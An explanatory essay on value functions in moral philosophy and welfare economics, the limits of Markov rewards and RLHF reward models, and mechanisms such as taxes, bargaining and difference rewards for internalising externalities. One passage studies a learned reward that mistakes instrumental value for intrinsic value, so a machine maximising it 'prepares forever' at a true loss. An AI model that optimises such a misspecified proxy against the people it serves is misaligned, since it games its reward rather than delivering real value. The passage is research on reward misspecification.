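Dietrich and List propose representing a moral theory by specifying which properties of the options matter in each context and how sets of those properties compare in weight. An option is right if its relevant properties are at least as weighty as those of every other available option.

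An option's relevant properties can depend on the alternatives. Whether a meal is vegetarian depends only on the meal, but whether it has the most calories on the menu also depends on the other meals. Politeness, too, depends on what else is on offer. In the satisficing theory, the only relevant property is having at least 0.8 times as much welfare as every alternative.

A property can also depend on who is choosing. In Dietrich and List's version of a case from Bernard Williams, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people but offers to spare nine if a traveller, Jim, kills the tenth. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim should accept. If it also matters whether the chooser does the killing, and this outweighs any number of deaths, he should refuse. The two theories agree about the facts but differ over which properties count.

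This approach can also make sense of verdicts that seem to form a cycle. Dietrich and List discuss a case based on the work of Larry Temkin, with three options:

- curing one young person of a terminal illness, which produces 5,000 units of welfare
- saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, which produces 10,000
- saving several billion people from a very slight impairment, which produces 15,000

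Suppose we think that preventing the considerable impairments is better than curing the terminal illness, and that preventing the slight impairments is better than preventing the considerable ones. Suppose we also think that curing the terminal illness is better than preventing the slight impairments, because it would be disrespectful to let someone die to spare others a small inconvenience. These judgments form a cycle, so no function that values each option by itself can represent them.

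The cycle disappears if we count disrespect as a property that the third option has only when the first is available. If we subtract 12,000 for disrespect, for example, the slight impairments score 15,000 against the considerable ones but only 3,000 against the terminal illness. When all three options are available, the considerable impairments score highest, at 10,000.

Dietrich and List call this theory non-consequentialist because one of its relevant properties depends on what else is on offer. Someone who includes the rejected options in the outcome could call it consequentialist. This disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "consequentialist", since both sides would use the same numbers and make the same choices.

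The two-part approach can also become empty, because it can reproduce any verdicts if "being this option in this context" counts as a property. Dietrich and List accept this and say that we first have to decide which properties could plausibly matter.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because staying home would be cowardly.

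Maurice can avoid the cycle by distinguishing two ways of staying at home. His favourite outcome is staying at home after turning down Rome, followed by Rome, the mountains, and staying at home after turning down the mountains. Broome's rule allows this distinction if it is rational to care about being a coward. If Maurice's preferences changed only because the brochure was printed in blue ink, the rule would not let him distinguish outcomes by ink colour, and his preferences would be inconsistent.

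Broome's rule blocks the trivial method, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are rational. Someone who thinks that no preference is irrational in itself could still distinguish outcomes by the colour of the ink. We can't settle the matter by watching what Maurice does either, because he can never choose between his two ways of staying at home, each of which requires turning down a different trip. The rule therefore supports Sen's claim that consistency depends on values or norms from outside the choices.

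### Is it enough to match the verdicts?

Some philosophers think that if we found a value function that gives the right verdict in every case, without using the trivial method, we could want nothing more from it. Jamie Dreier argued that if two moral theories agree about which acts are right in every possible case, they are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He reasoned that we have no clear idea of a "good outcome" apart from the idea of an outcome we should choose.

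In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, the philosopher S. Andrew Schroeder replies that moral theories also explain why acts are right or wrong. A follower of Kant and a consequentialist could condemn exactly the same lies, the first because lying fails to respect people and the second because it leads to a worse outcome.

Schroeder also thinks we can distinguish a good outcome from one we should choose. He takes an example from Robert Nozick, who imagined a theory on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings, but must never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and more for one being can make up for less for another. The constraint only sorts acts into those that violate it and those that don't. It seems natural to say that, on this theory, happiness makes outcomes good and the constraint limits how we may pursue happiness.

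Combining the two parts into one ranking loses information. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many people would say this is wrong even though it has a better outcome than respecting those wishes would. A single ranking has to put the doctor's act below every permissible alternative. The act may end up next to giving slightly too little to charity, which is also wrong but has a worse outcome than the permissible alternatives. Schroeder suggests that acts like the doctor's may call for different responses than acts like giving too little, for example when we decide whether to punish or forgive.

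An agent that only has to choose an act may not need to know the difference, but the explanation is useful when the agent faces a new kind of case, such as one involving risk. Suppose we want a value function to rule out breaking a promise for any gain up to 50. A penalty of 60 would do this, and so would a penalty of 6,000. Now suppose an act brings a gain of 10 but has a 1% chance of making the agent break the promise. The act's expected value is 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 with the smaller penalty, so the agent should go ahead, but 10 − 60 = −50 with the larger one, so it should not.

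Both penalties fit the verdicts in cases without risk. Dreier could reply that the function must also match the verdicts about risky acts. This is true, but someone has to reach those verdicts first, probably by thinking about why it is wrong to break promises.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar puts his non-consequentialist theory into consequentialist form so that he can apply decision theory to it, without accepting consequentialism. Schroeder warns that this can change the theory. Some Kantians hold that whether an act is permissible depends on the principle the person is acting on, which is settled before anyone knows the outcome, so to them it makes no sense to say that an act has an even chance of fulfilling a duty.

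He also gives a practical example from health economics. Disability-adjusted life years measure health lost to illness and early death, and the simplest way to use them is to add them up. In 1996, Christopher Murray discussed evidence that most people also care about how health is distributed. Murray left distribution out because the evidence conflicted and the basis for these concerns was contentious. A value function could have included distribution, but the simple total became the default, and changing it required a broad consensus.

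Another objection is that the explanation may be backwards. The philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because breaking them is wrong. If so, a value function can't explain why Abe should keep his promise, because we had to know that he should before we could choose the penalty. Defenders reply that Abe's special responsibility for his own actions gives him a reason to prefer keeping his promise, and that this reason doesn't depend on a prior judgment about what he should do.

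Schroeder seems right that two theories can agree on every verdict and still differ. He also points out that two popular arguments for putting theories into consequentialist form are incompatible. Douglas Portmore thinks the consequentialist version of a theory can be more plausible than the original, which is impossible if, as Dreier thinks, they are the same theory.

### When choices change with the framing

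Economists face a similar problem when they use people's choices to measure welfare. If someone always chooses x over y, economists usually infer that x is better for that person. But choices often vary with things that seem irrelevant, such as which option is the default or which one comes first on a list.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed a way to do welfare economics in these cases. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, neither ranks above the other. They proved that, among criteria that never overrule a person's choices, this one ranks the most pairs.

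The ranking can never contain a cycle, because Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. A person offered all three could not choose y, because x would be available, and could not choose z or x for the same reason.

The ranking may still fail to be transitive. Someone who makes the choices described above about the three health programmes never chooses the terminal illness when the considerable impairments are available, and never chooses the slight impairments when the terminal illness is available. So the considerable impairments rank above the terminal illness, which ranks above the slight impairments. But the considerable and slight impairments have no ranking against each other, because the person chooses the slight ones when only those two are available and the considerable ones when all three are.

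How much of the ranking the method can recover depends on how strongly the framing affects people. Suppose a person chooses among ten options worth 1 to 10 to them, and the default option gets a bonus because people tend to stick with it. If we observe every menu with every possible default, we can count how many of the 45 pairs of options the method can rank.

| Bonus for the default | Pairs with a ranking | Pairs without |
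|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 9 |
| 5.5 | 10 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 0 | 45 |

When the default gets a bonus of 1.5, the person will choose a default worth 6 over an option worth 7, but not over one worth 8. Only the nine pairs of neighbouring options lose their ranking. With a bonus of 9.5, the person always chooses the default. Every option is then chosen over every other in some situation, so no pair keeps its ranking.

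Collecting more data doesn't solve this problem, because each new situation can reveal a conflict and remove a pair from the ranking but can never restore one that earlier choices ruled out. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that choices might be almost useless as a guide to welfare if we included every conceivable situation. They allow economists to leave out some choices, such as those made when someone was confused or manipulated.

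People often disagree about which choices to leave out. Suppose you choose fruit a week in advance for Monday's snack, but when Monday comes you choose chocolate. Some people would trust the earlier choice, because you made it when you weren't tempted. Others would trust the later one, because you can appreciate chocolate properly only when you are about to eat it. Bernheim and Rangel say that we can't tell from the choices alone which one to trust, and their method leaves fruit and chocolate unranked.

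We could remove the conflict by treating "fruit, chosen by you a week ahead" and "fruit, chosen by you on the day" as different things. But if a canteen manager had to choose your snack, the options would be "fruit, chosen by the manager" and "chocolate, chosen by the manager", and you have never chosen between those. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest describing options only by features that stay the same when someone else makes the choice, which include the colour of a car but not the moment at which you chose it.

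This can go wrong with the polite guest, who never takes the big piece of cake when another is available, so the big piece ranks below the other two. Neither the medium nor the small piece ranks above the other, because the guest sometimes takes each when both are on offer. A host who used this ranking to serve the guest would never give them the big piece, although the guest might enjoy it most and would gladly accept it from the host. The guest's choices when nobody is watching would be better evidence of what they enjoy, but the host has to understand manners to know which choices to ignore.

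## How much of this can a machine's reward function express?

The value functions in the last two sections scored complete outcomes, so anything about an outcome could affect its score. In reinforcement learning, engineers usually give a machine a reward function, which is more limited. It assigns a number to each step, and the machine learns to maximize the total.

At each step the machine is in a *state*, a description of its current situation, and it chooses an *action*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current step, not on what happened earlier. Engineers often discount later rewards, for example by multiplying a reward by 0.9 for every step before it arrives. A policy's *expected return* is the average total of discounted rewards it produces.

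Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number the machine receives over time. This is known as the *reward hypothesis*.

### A task that no Markov reward fits

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines three kinds of task a designer might have in mind: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. It shows that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

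In one of their examples, a robot goes back and forth between a living room and a study, and in each room it can play music or stay silent. You want music in exactly one room and don't mind which, so two of the four policies are acceptable. Suppose silence earns 0, music in the living room adds L to the return, and music in the study adds S.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Silence in both rooms | No | 0 |
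| Music in the living room only | Yes | L |
| Music in the study only | Yes | S |
| Music in both rooms | No | L + S |

The acceptable policies have a higher return than silence only if L and S are both positive, but then music in both rooms has the highest return. Adding a reward for silence wouldn't help, because only the difference between the rewards for music and silence matters. As in the skater example, the value of one part depends on another, but the return just adds the parts up.

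Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. For each acceptable policy, and each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state, it calculates how often the machine will take each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so the requirements become linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards. All the acceptable policies must have the same return, and the others must have returns at least ε lower. If no rewards allow a positive ε, the task has no suitable reward function.

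In the music example, silence must be worth less than music in the study alone, so S must be at least ε. Music in both rooms must be worth less than music in the living room alone, so S must be at most −ε. Both conditions can hold only if ε is zero or negative.

Abel and colleagues tried random tasks in small environments. In nearly every setting they tested, some tasks had no suitable reward. This was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

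### When the reward hypothesis holds

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which preferences a reward can represent. It starts from preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some utility function represents them. We can then define the reward for each step as the change in utility when that step is added to the history. These rewards sum to the utility of the whole history, up to a constant, but calculating them may require remembering everything that has happened.

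A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let A and B be two ways for a history to continue, and let t be a step that comes before them. The axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, the same for every A and B, such that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations or leave it unchanged, but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom in terms of lotteries so that it doesn't presuppose utilities. If γ(t) is 1, the axiom requires indifference between two fair coin flips, one with outcomes "t, then A" and B, and the other with outcomes "t, then B" and A.

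They proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward r such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every step t and history h. They have also published a version of the proof that a computer can check.

Your preferences about music violate the fifth axiom. After silence in the living room you want music in the study, but after music in the living room you want silence in the study. No nonnegative γ(t) can produce both preferences.

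### Adding memory to the state

The usual fix is to include the relevant history in the state. If the robot's state in the study includes what it did in the living room, the reward there can be 1 for doing the opposite and 0 for doing the same.

Memory can also make a machine cautious about risk. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of preferring a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Maximising the expected square root of the return would produce this preference, because that value is about 2.24 for the sure return and 1.66 for the gamble. But a reward of 1 then adds 1 to the square root if the machine has nothing so far, and only 0.41 if it already has 1. Skalse and Abate proved that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can make this kind of adjustment for all trajectories.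 It becomes possible if the state includes the total so far and, where there is discounting, the number of steps taken.

How hard the task is to learn depends on how much the state has to include. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes a robot in an office that must complete sub-tasks in a fixed order, earning rewards of 1, 2 and 10. A "reward machine" tracks the robot's current stage. If the office has 100 positions and the task has four stages, counting the finished one, there are 400 states. If the state instead included the robot's last 20 moves, each in one of four directions, there would be over a trillion possible sequences. The robot would never see most of them, so it couldn't learn from experience what to do after each one.

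Someone therefore has to decide which parts of the history matter, as with the menu in the cake example.

### What memory cannot fix

Even a function of complete histories can't represent preferences that violate one of the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can cause such a violation.

Suppose a regulator wants the dye works to earn as much as possible while keeping its expected damage to the laundry at or below 20. An output of 6 causes damage of 24, so the regulator prefers an output of 4. Now suppose there is an even chance that a strike will stop production. Planning to produce 6 then has expected damage of 12 and expected profit of 18, while planning to produce 4 has expected damage of 8 and expected profit of 16. Both plans are within the limit, so the regulator prefers 6. This violates the independence axiom, because adding the same chance of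 a strike to both options has reversed the regulator's preference.

Skalse and Abate found a similar limit for machines with several goals. Suppose one reward function measures the owner's interests and another the laundry's. A single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on the two returns only if some weighted sum of the two rewards also can. They note that this resembles Harsanyi's theorem about combining people's utilities.

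The result rules out many other ways to combine goals, except in special cases. Suppose one policy gives the owner a return of 10 and the laundry 0, another does the reverse, and a third alternates between them and gives each 5. A rule that maximises the lower return picks the third policy. A weighted sum can't rank the third policy above both of the others, because the third policy's score is the average of the other two scores.

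Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank every policy correctly, a demanding test. If only one policy is acceptable and it always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for anything else will make it optimal. They reply that machines in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones. This is a good reason to consider more than the best policy, but a reward could misrank some policies without doing much harm. They leave open how much a machine could lose by using a reward that ranks policies only approximately.

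Skalse and Abate also consider *modal* tasks, which concern what a machine could do as well as what it does. Suppose a robot must always be able to return to where it started. If a door in the building locks behind it, a penalty for going through that door expresses the task. In a building where the door stays unlocked, the same penalty would keep the robot out of rooms it could safely enter. They proved that every modal task has a suitable reward in each particular environment. But if the task really depends on what is possible, no single reward works in all environments, so a designer who doesn't know which doors lock can't write the reward in advance.

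### Using more than one reward

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the music problem without memory by using two rewards. Playing music earns a "music" reward of 1 and a "quiet" reward of −1, and silence earns 0 of each. A policy is acceptable if its music return is at least 2 and its quiet return is at least −8. The returns below assume a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the living room.

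| Policy | Music return | Quiet return | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence in both rooms | 0 | 0 | No |
| Music in the living room only | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| Music in the study only | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| Music in both rooms | 10 | −10 | No |

Miura proved that this method can separate any acceptable policies from any unacceptable ones, as long as each policy always takes the same action in the same state and no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. But it may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, and even ten states with two actions each allow 1,024 policies. It also doesn't rank the policies within each group.

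Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to a language. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences over policies that the rewards produce together. More expressive languages may be harder to use. With Markov rewards, a machine can calculate the return from one state using the returns from the states that follow it. According to Abel and Ho, constraints can express more than Markov rewards and still allow this kind of calculation, while rankings that put one goal strictly before another can also express more but don't allow it.

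It overstates the 2021 result to say that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. In an environment with only one state, a Markov reward can express any set of acceptable policies by giving 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, ask whether living things have goals that a reward can express. They accept that having many goals isn't itself a problem. For example, water is worth more to a thirsty animal, but we can include thirst in the state. They think the difficulty comes from limits on survival, because an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a limit has the same kind of goal as the regulator. This is true if the limit is strict. If the animal trades food against risk at a fixed rate,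 a reward function can express its goal by including a penalty for dying.

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution violates completeness, because there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better. This argument is less relevant to individual agents, since a grasshopper could have a complete ranking of its own options even if nothing ranks grasshoppers against grass.

### Fixed weights in different contexts

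*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI assistants, which have to balance goals such as helpfulness, truthfulness and privacy. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a patient's medical record. Sending the full record scores 9 for helpfulness and sending an anonymous summary scores 5, while both score 8 for accuracy. These scores are the same whether the request comes from the patient's doctor or employer, but only the doctor should get the full record.

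No fixed weights can produce both verdicts, because each answer gets the same total in both contexts and the same answer wins both times. This holds even if the scores aren't added, since any function gives the same result when its inputs are the same.

The problem disappears if we add a variable for whether the person asking has a right to the record, and subtract 100 for sending it to someone who doesn't. Zhou and colleagues agree that a single number can work if it depends on the variables that decide the case. They think the hard part is identifying those variables, especially when the people affected, such as the patient, aren't in the conversation.

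They also propose a test for whether a single score is good enough. Its rankings should agree closely with the judgements of people or institutions, the actions it recommends should rarely break an applicable constraint, and neither result should get much worse in unusual or adversarial situations.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody can write down every variable that matters in a conversation, so AI companies usually learn part of the reward from people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a reward model to their choices. The model usually assumes that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

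1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))),

where r is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a larger difference makes the choice more predictable.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the effects of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's judgements but isn't part of the model's input. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Low-income students badly need to hear about a government grant, but most users who give feedback have high incomes and would rather read about something else.

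Suppose the chatbot has room for one of three topics, and three groups of students get the following utilities from them.

| Group | Share of students | Essay advice | Interview advice | Grant information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 55% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle income | 25% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Low income | 20% | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Average utility | | 2.10 | 2.25 | 5.05 |
| Average share of comparisons won | | 55% | 62.5% | 32.5% |

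Essay advice wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the other topics. Interview advice wins only 45% against essay advice but 80% against grant information, for an average of 62.5%. Ranking options by this average is equivalent to a voting rule called the *Borda count*.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks options by their average share of wins if the training data compare every pair equally often. When the model fits the data as well as possible, each option's predicted average share equals its actual share. A higher reward always means a higher predicted share, so ranking the options by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual share. The model therefore ranks interview advice first and grant information last.

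Other rules would choose differently. Essay advice beats each rival in a majority vote, and grant information has by far the highest average utility. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists weaknesses that reward models inherit from the Borda count, including that they may reject an option that beats every rival.

The ranking also depends on which other options are in the data. Without grant information, essay advice would beat interview advice by 55% to 45%, reversing their order. People can exploit this dependence by misreporting their preferences. If high-income students who make up 25% of all students pretended to like interview advice least, its average would fall to 50%. Grant information would rise to 45%, and essay advice would win with 55%.

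More comparisons wouldn't help the low-income students, because they would make the same choices if grant information were worth 2,000 to them instead of 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. They also found conditions under which the usual method does recover it, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option independently. Giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage if a small group has dangerous ones.

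As a partial remedy, they trained models to predict a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. Some people in the training data had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the data didn't label which standard each had used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. A model that scored each answer by the bottom of its predicted range did so for 13.4%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

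This caution wouldn't help the low-income students, because most students like grant information least. A better solution is to include income in the model's input. The reward for each topic can then depend on who is asking, and the chatbot can tell low-income students about the grant without telling everyone else.

Pooling people's choices can also produce a cycle, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) discusses. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. As with the earlier cycles, no way of giving each option a single score can fit all three preferences.

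A reward model that can't distinguish A from C misses this cycle, but it has to predict an even split between them. Dong and colleagues show that more detailed descriptions of the answers lose less information but can reveal more cycles. A model could ignore the extra detail, so adding it never worsens the best possible fit. In their experiments, though, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

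Information about who is choosing can remove a cycle. If three equally large groups rank the options A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, their pooled choices produce the cycle above, even though each group is consistent. A reward that depends on the group can represent all three rankings.

Even one person's choices can be misleading, because people often choose things for what they lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a reward model can count this instrumental value as value in itself. Suppose a machine waits for 98 steps at a reward of 0, spends one unpleasant step on preparation at −1, and then receives 100. Repeated, this cycle averages 0.99 per step. If the learned reward for preparation is 5, because people value what comes next, the cycle scores 1.05 per step and endless preparation scores 5. A machine that maximises the learned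 reward will prepare forever, at a true reward of −1 per step.

### Effects missing from the data

A learned reward can include harm to third parties only if the harm affects the training data. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a method in which designers list a task's objectives, ask why each matters, choose measurable outcomes that reflect them, and fit weights to people's preferences. If the designers don't list the laundry's costs or anything that varies with them, no choice of weights can account for them.

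Suppose a reward model for the dye works takes only daily output as input, and the laundry closes on Sundays, when the dye does no damage. The best plan is to produce 4 units a day from Monday to Saturday and 6 on Sunday, for a combined weekly gain of 6 × 16 + 36 = 132. Even if the people giving feedback count the laundry's costs correctly, the model can't distinguish Sunday from other days, so it can learn only the average damage, about 3.43 per unit. At that rate, the best output is about 4.29 units every day, for a combined weekly gain of about 128.6.

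This loss is small, and adding the day of the week to the input would remove it. If the people who give feedback look only at the owner's profit, the model learns to recommend 6 units every day, and the combined gain falls to 108. Adding the day wouldn't help then, because the owner's profit is highest at 6 units every day.

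## How can an agent be made to count the costs it puts on others?

The owner of the dye works could know exactly what the laundry loses and still produce 6 units, because none of the loss falls on the owner. *Internalising* an externality means changing an agent's objective or incentives so that its choices reflect the costs and benefits it creates for others. Economists usually do this with payments, but engineers can also rewrite a machine's objective directly.

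### Taxing the damage

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges an agent for the harm that each extra unit of its activity does to others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives Pigou's example of industrial smoke. Each unit of dye does 4 of damage to the laundry, so the tax is 4 a unit. The owner now earns 12q − q² − 4q = 8q − q², which is also the formula for the combined gain, and so chooses an output of 4. The owner keeps 16, the government collects 16, and the laundry still loses 16.

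The tax works because it varies with the damage. If the government charged a fixed fee of 16 instead, the owner would earn 12q − q² − 16 and would still choose 6 units. Whether the government taxes the dye in the river or the output also matters. Suppose a cleaner process costs 1 a unit and cuts the damage from 4 a unit to 1. Adopting it would save the owner 3 a unit in tax if the tax were on damage, but nothing if the tax were 4 on every unit of output.

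Using the tax revenue to compensate the laundry in full would remove the laundry's own reason to avoid harm. Suppose the laundry could buy a filter for 10 that makes the dye harmless. Without compensation, it would buy the filter to avoid a loss of 16. The tax would then fall to zero, output would rise to 6, and the combined gain would be 36 − 10 = 26. With full compensation, the laundry would have no losses to avoid, so it would not buy the filter.

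The same reasoning applies to machines that learn. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) discusses a standard routing problem in which drivers choose between two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide one. If everybody takes it, every trip lasts an hour. A planner who sent half the drivers along each road would cut the average to 0.75 hours, and a toll worth half an hour on the narrow road would have the same effect. Agents that learn to take the narrow road are minimising the cost their designer gave them, so a toll would shorten the average trip but a better learning algorithm wouldn't.

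### Bargaining over the river

Ronald Coase argued that the two businesses may be able to solve the problem without a tax. As in the earlier bargaining example, they agree on 4 units whether the law lets the dye works use the river or lets the laundry forbid dye, because from any other output they could move to 4 and share the extra gain.

Who holds the right determines only who pays. If the dye works holds the right, the laundry pays at least 4, to cover the dye works' lost profit, and at most 8, the damage the laundry avoids. If the laundry holds the right, the dye works pays at least 16, to cover the damage, and at most 32, its whole profit.

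*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (2024) gives clear property rights and low transaction costs as the two main conditions for Coase's result. If nobody knows who has the right to the river, neither side knows what it is buying. Transaction costs are the costs of reaching and enforcing a deal. Suppose they come to 5. If the dye works has the right, a deal would gain only 4, so the two sides don't make one and their combined gain stays at 12. If the laundry has the right, a deal gains 16, so they make one and keep 16 − 5 = 11. The assignment of rights therefore affects output as well as who pays.

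The two sides also need to know enough about each other's gains to find a deal. For output to be the same whichever side holds the right, how much each side values the water must not depend on how much money it has. A poor household might be able to pay at most £500 to stop a factory's smoke but refuse to accept less than £5,000 to put up with it. The factory would then keep emitting smoke if it had the right to, and might stop if the household had the right to clean air.

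*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* also asks whether bargaining can work when neither side knows its own preferences at the start. In its model, an upstream firm repeatedly chooses among actions and learns from experience which are profitable. The downstream firm can offer it payments for taking particular actions. A learner's *regret* is the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned from the best choice. If the upstream firm's regret per round shrinks to zero, the downstream firm can choose payments that make the combined regret per round shrink to zero too.

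*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) reviews an earlier finding that two learning agents may never reach the best outcome if neither has property rights. Helou then extends this work to actions with lasting effects, such as releasing dye that builds up in a river. One agent first finds out which payments change the other's behaviour, then uses them. Their combined result approaches the best possible one, provided the other agent learns reasonably well and explores suitably.

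### Rewarding truthful reports

An official who wants to set the tax has to find out how much damage the dye does, and might ask the laundry's owner. But if answering costs the owner nothing, the owner has a reason to exaggerate. A claim of 12 a unit would lead to a tax that shuts the dye works down. The owner of the dye works, in turn, has a reason to say that the dye is harmless.

In 1973 the economist Theodore Groves described payments that remove the incentive to lie. The official asks each side to report its gains or losses at every output, chooses the output with the highest reported total, and pays each side the value that the other side reported for that output. The laundry reports a loss, so the dye works pays the official that amount.

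If both reports are true, the official chooses 4 units. The dye works earns 32 and pays 16, and the laundry loses 16 and receives 32. Each side ends up with 16, which equals the whole combined gain.

Suppose the laundry claims damage of 6 a unit instead. The reported total is then 12q − q² − 6q, which is highest at 3 units. The laundry actually loses 12 and receives the works' profit of 27, leaving it with 15, less than if it had told the truth.

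This is true of any lie, because the laundry ends up with

(the works' reported profit) − (the laundry's true damage),

while the official maximises

(the works' reported profit) − (the laundry's reported damage).

If the laundry tells the truth, the two formulas are the same, and the official picks the output that the laundry would have picked. A lie can only make the official maximise something else. This holds whether or not the dye works is honest, so the laundry doesn't need to guess what the dye works will say.

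The official collects 16 and pays out 32, which leaves a deficit of 16. Edward Clarke's version of the scheme avoids the deficit by subtracting from what each side receives the most that the other side could have had in its absence. Without the laundry, the dye works would earn 36, so the laundry receives 32 − 36 = −4. That means it pays 4, the profit that its presence costs the dye works. Without the dye works, the laundry would lose nothing, so the dye works still pays 16. The amount subtracted for each side doesn't depend on that side's own report, so telling the truth is still best.

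The official now has a surplus of 20. Returning it could give the two sides a reason to lie again if each side's share depended on its own report. The scheme also fails if the two sides lie together. The dye works could pay the laundry 10 to report no damage. The official would then choose 6 units and collect nothing. The dye works would end up with 26 instead of 16, and the laundry with −14 instead of −20, but the combined gain would be back at 12.

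The table compares the methods so far. The bargains assume that the two sides split the gain equally.

| Method | Output | Dye works | Laundry | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 36 | −24 | 0 |
| Tax of 4 a unit | 4 | 16 | −16 | 16 |
| Bargain, works holds the right | 4 | 38 | −22 | 0 |
| Bargain, laundry holds the right | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Groves payments, Clarke's version | 4 | 16 | −20 | 20 |

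### Difference rewards

The designer of a machine can skip the payments and choose what the machine maximises. One option is to reward every machine with the total value for everybody. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, proposed subtracting from this total what it would be without the machine:

D = G(everyone's actions) − G(everyone's actions, with this agent's removed).

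They named this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees the world as it would have been without him, but it is now usually called a *difference reward*.

Suppose a machine runs the dye works, and the laundry would earn 30 if the river were clean. The total value is 30 + 8q − q². Without the dye works it would be 30, so the difference reward is 8q − q², and the machine chooses 4 units.

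The machine's own choice can't affect the second term, so any choice that raises its difference reward raises the total by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* points out that subtracting any other quantity the agent can't affect would work too. Clarke's payments have the same structure, but the official has to rely on reports, while the designer has to measure or estimate the total directly.

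Subtracting the second term makes learning easier. Suppose the laundry's earnings with a clean river vary between 10 and 50 from day to day. If the machine's reward is the total, the reward can change by 40 for reasons unrelated to dye, while cutting output from 6 to 4 raises it by only 4. The machine would need many days of experience to learn that cutting output helps. The difference reward removes this variation because the laundry's clean-river earnings appear in both terms and cancel.

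Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated networks that carry packets of data. Routers often send packets along the path that is quickest for those packets, which can slow all the other traffic. An extreme case is Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes every journey longer. In their example, six travellers split evenly between two routes, and each has a cost of 83. A new road then connects the routes. The first traveller to use this shortcut lowers their own cost from 83 to 81 but raises the combined cost of the other five by 28. Travellers who consider only their own cost keep switching until everyone has a cost of 92.

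With a difference reward, the first traveller would lose 26 by switching and would stay on the old route. In the experiments, routers that learned from difference rewards almost always avoided the paradox, although they had only rough estimates of the costs. Routers that used the shortest path had costs per packet up to 32% higher, even though they knew the current load everywhere in the network.

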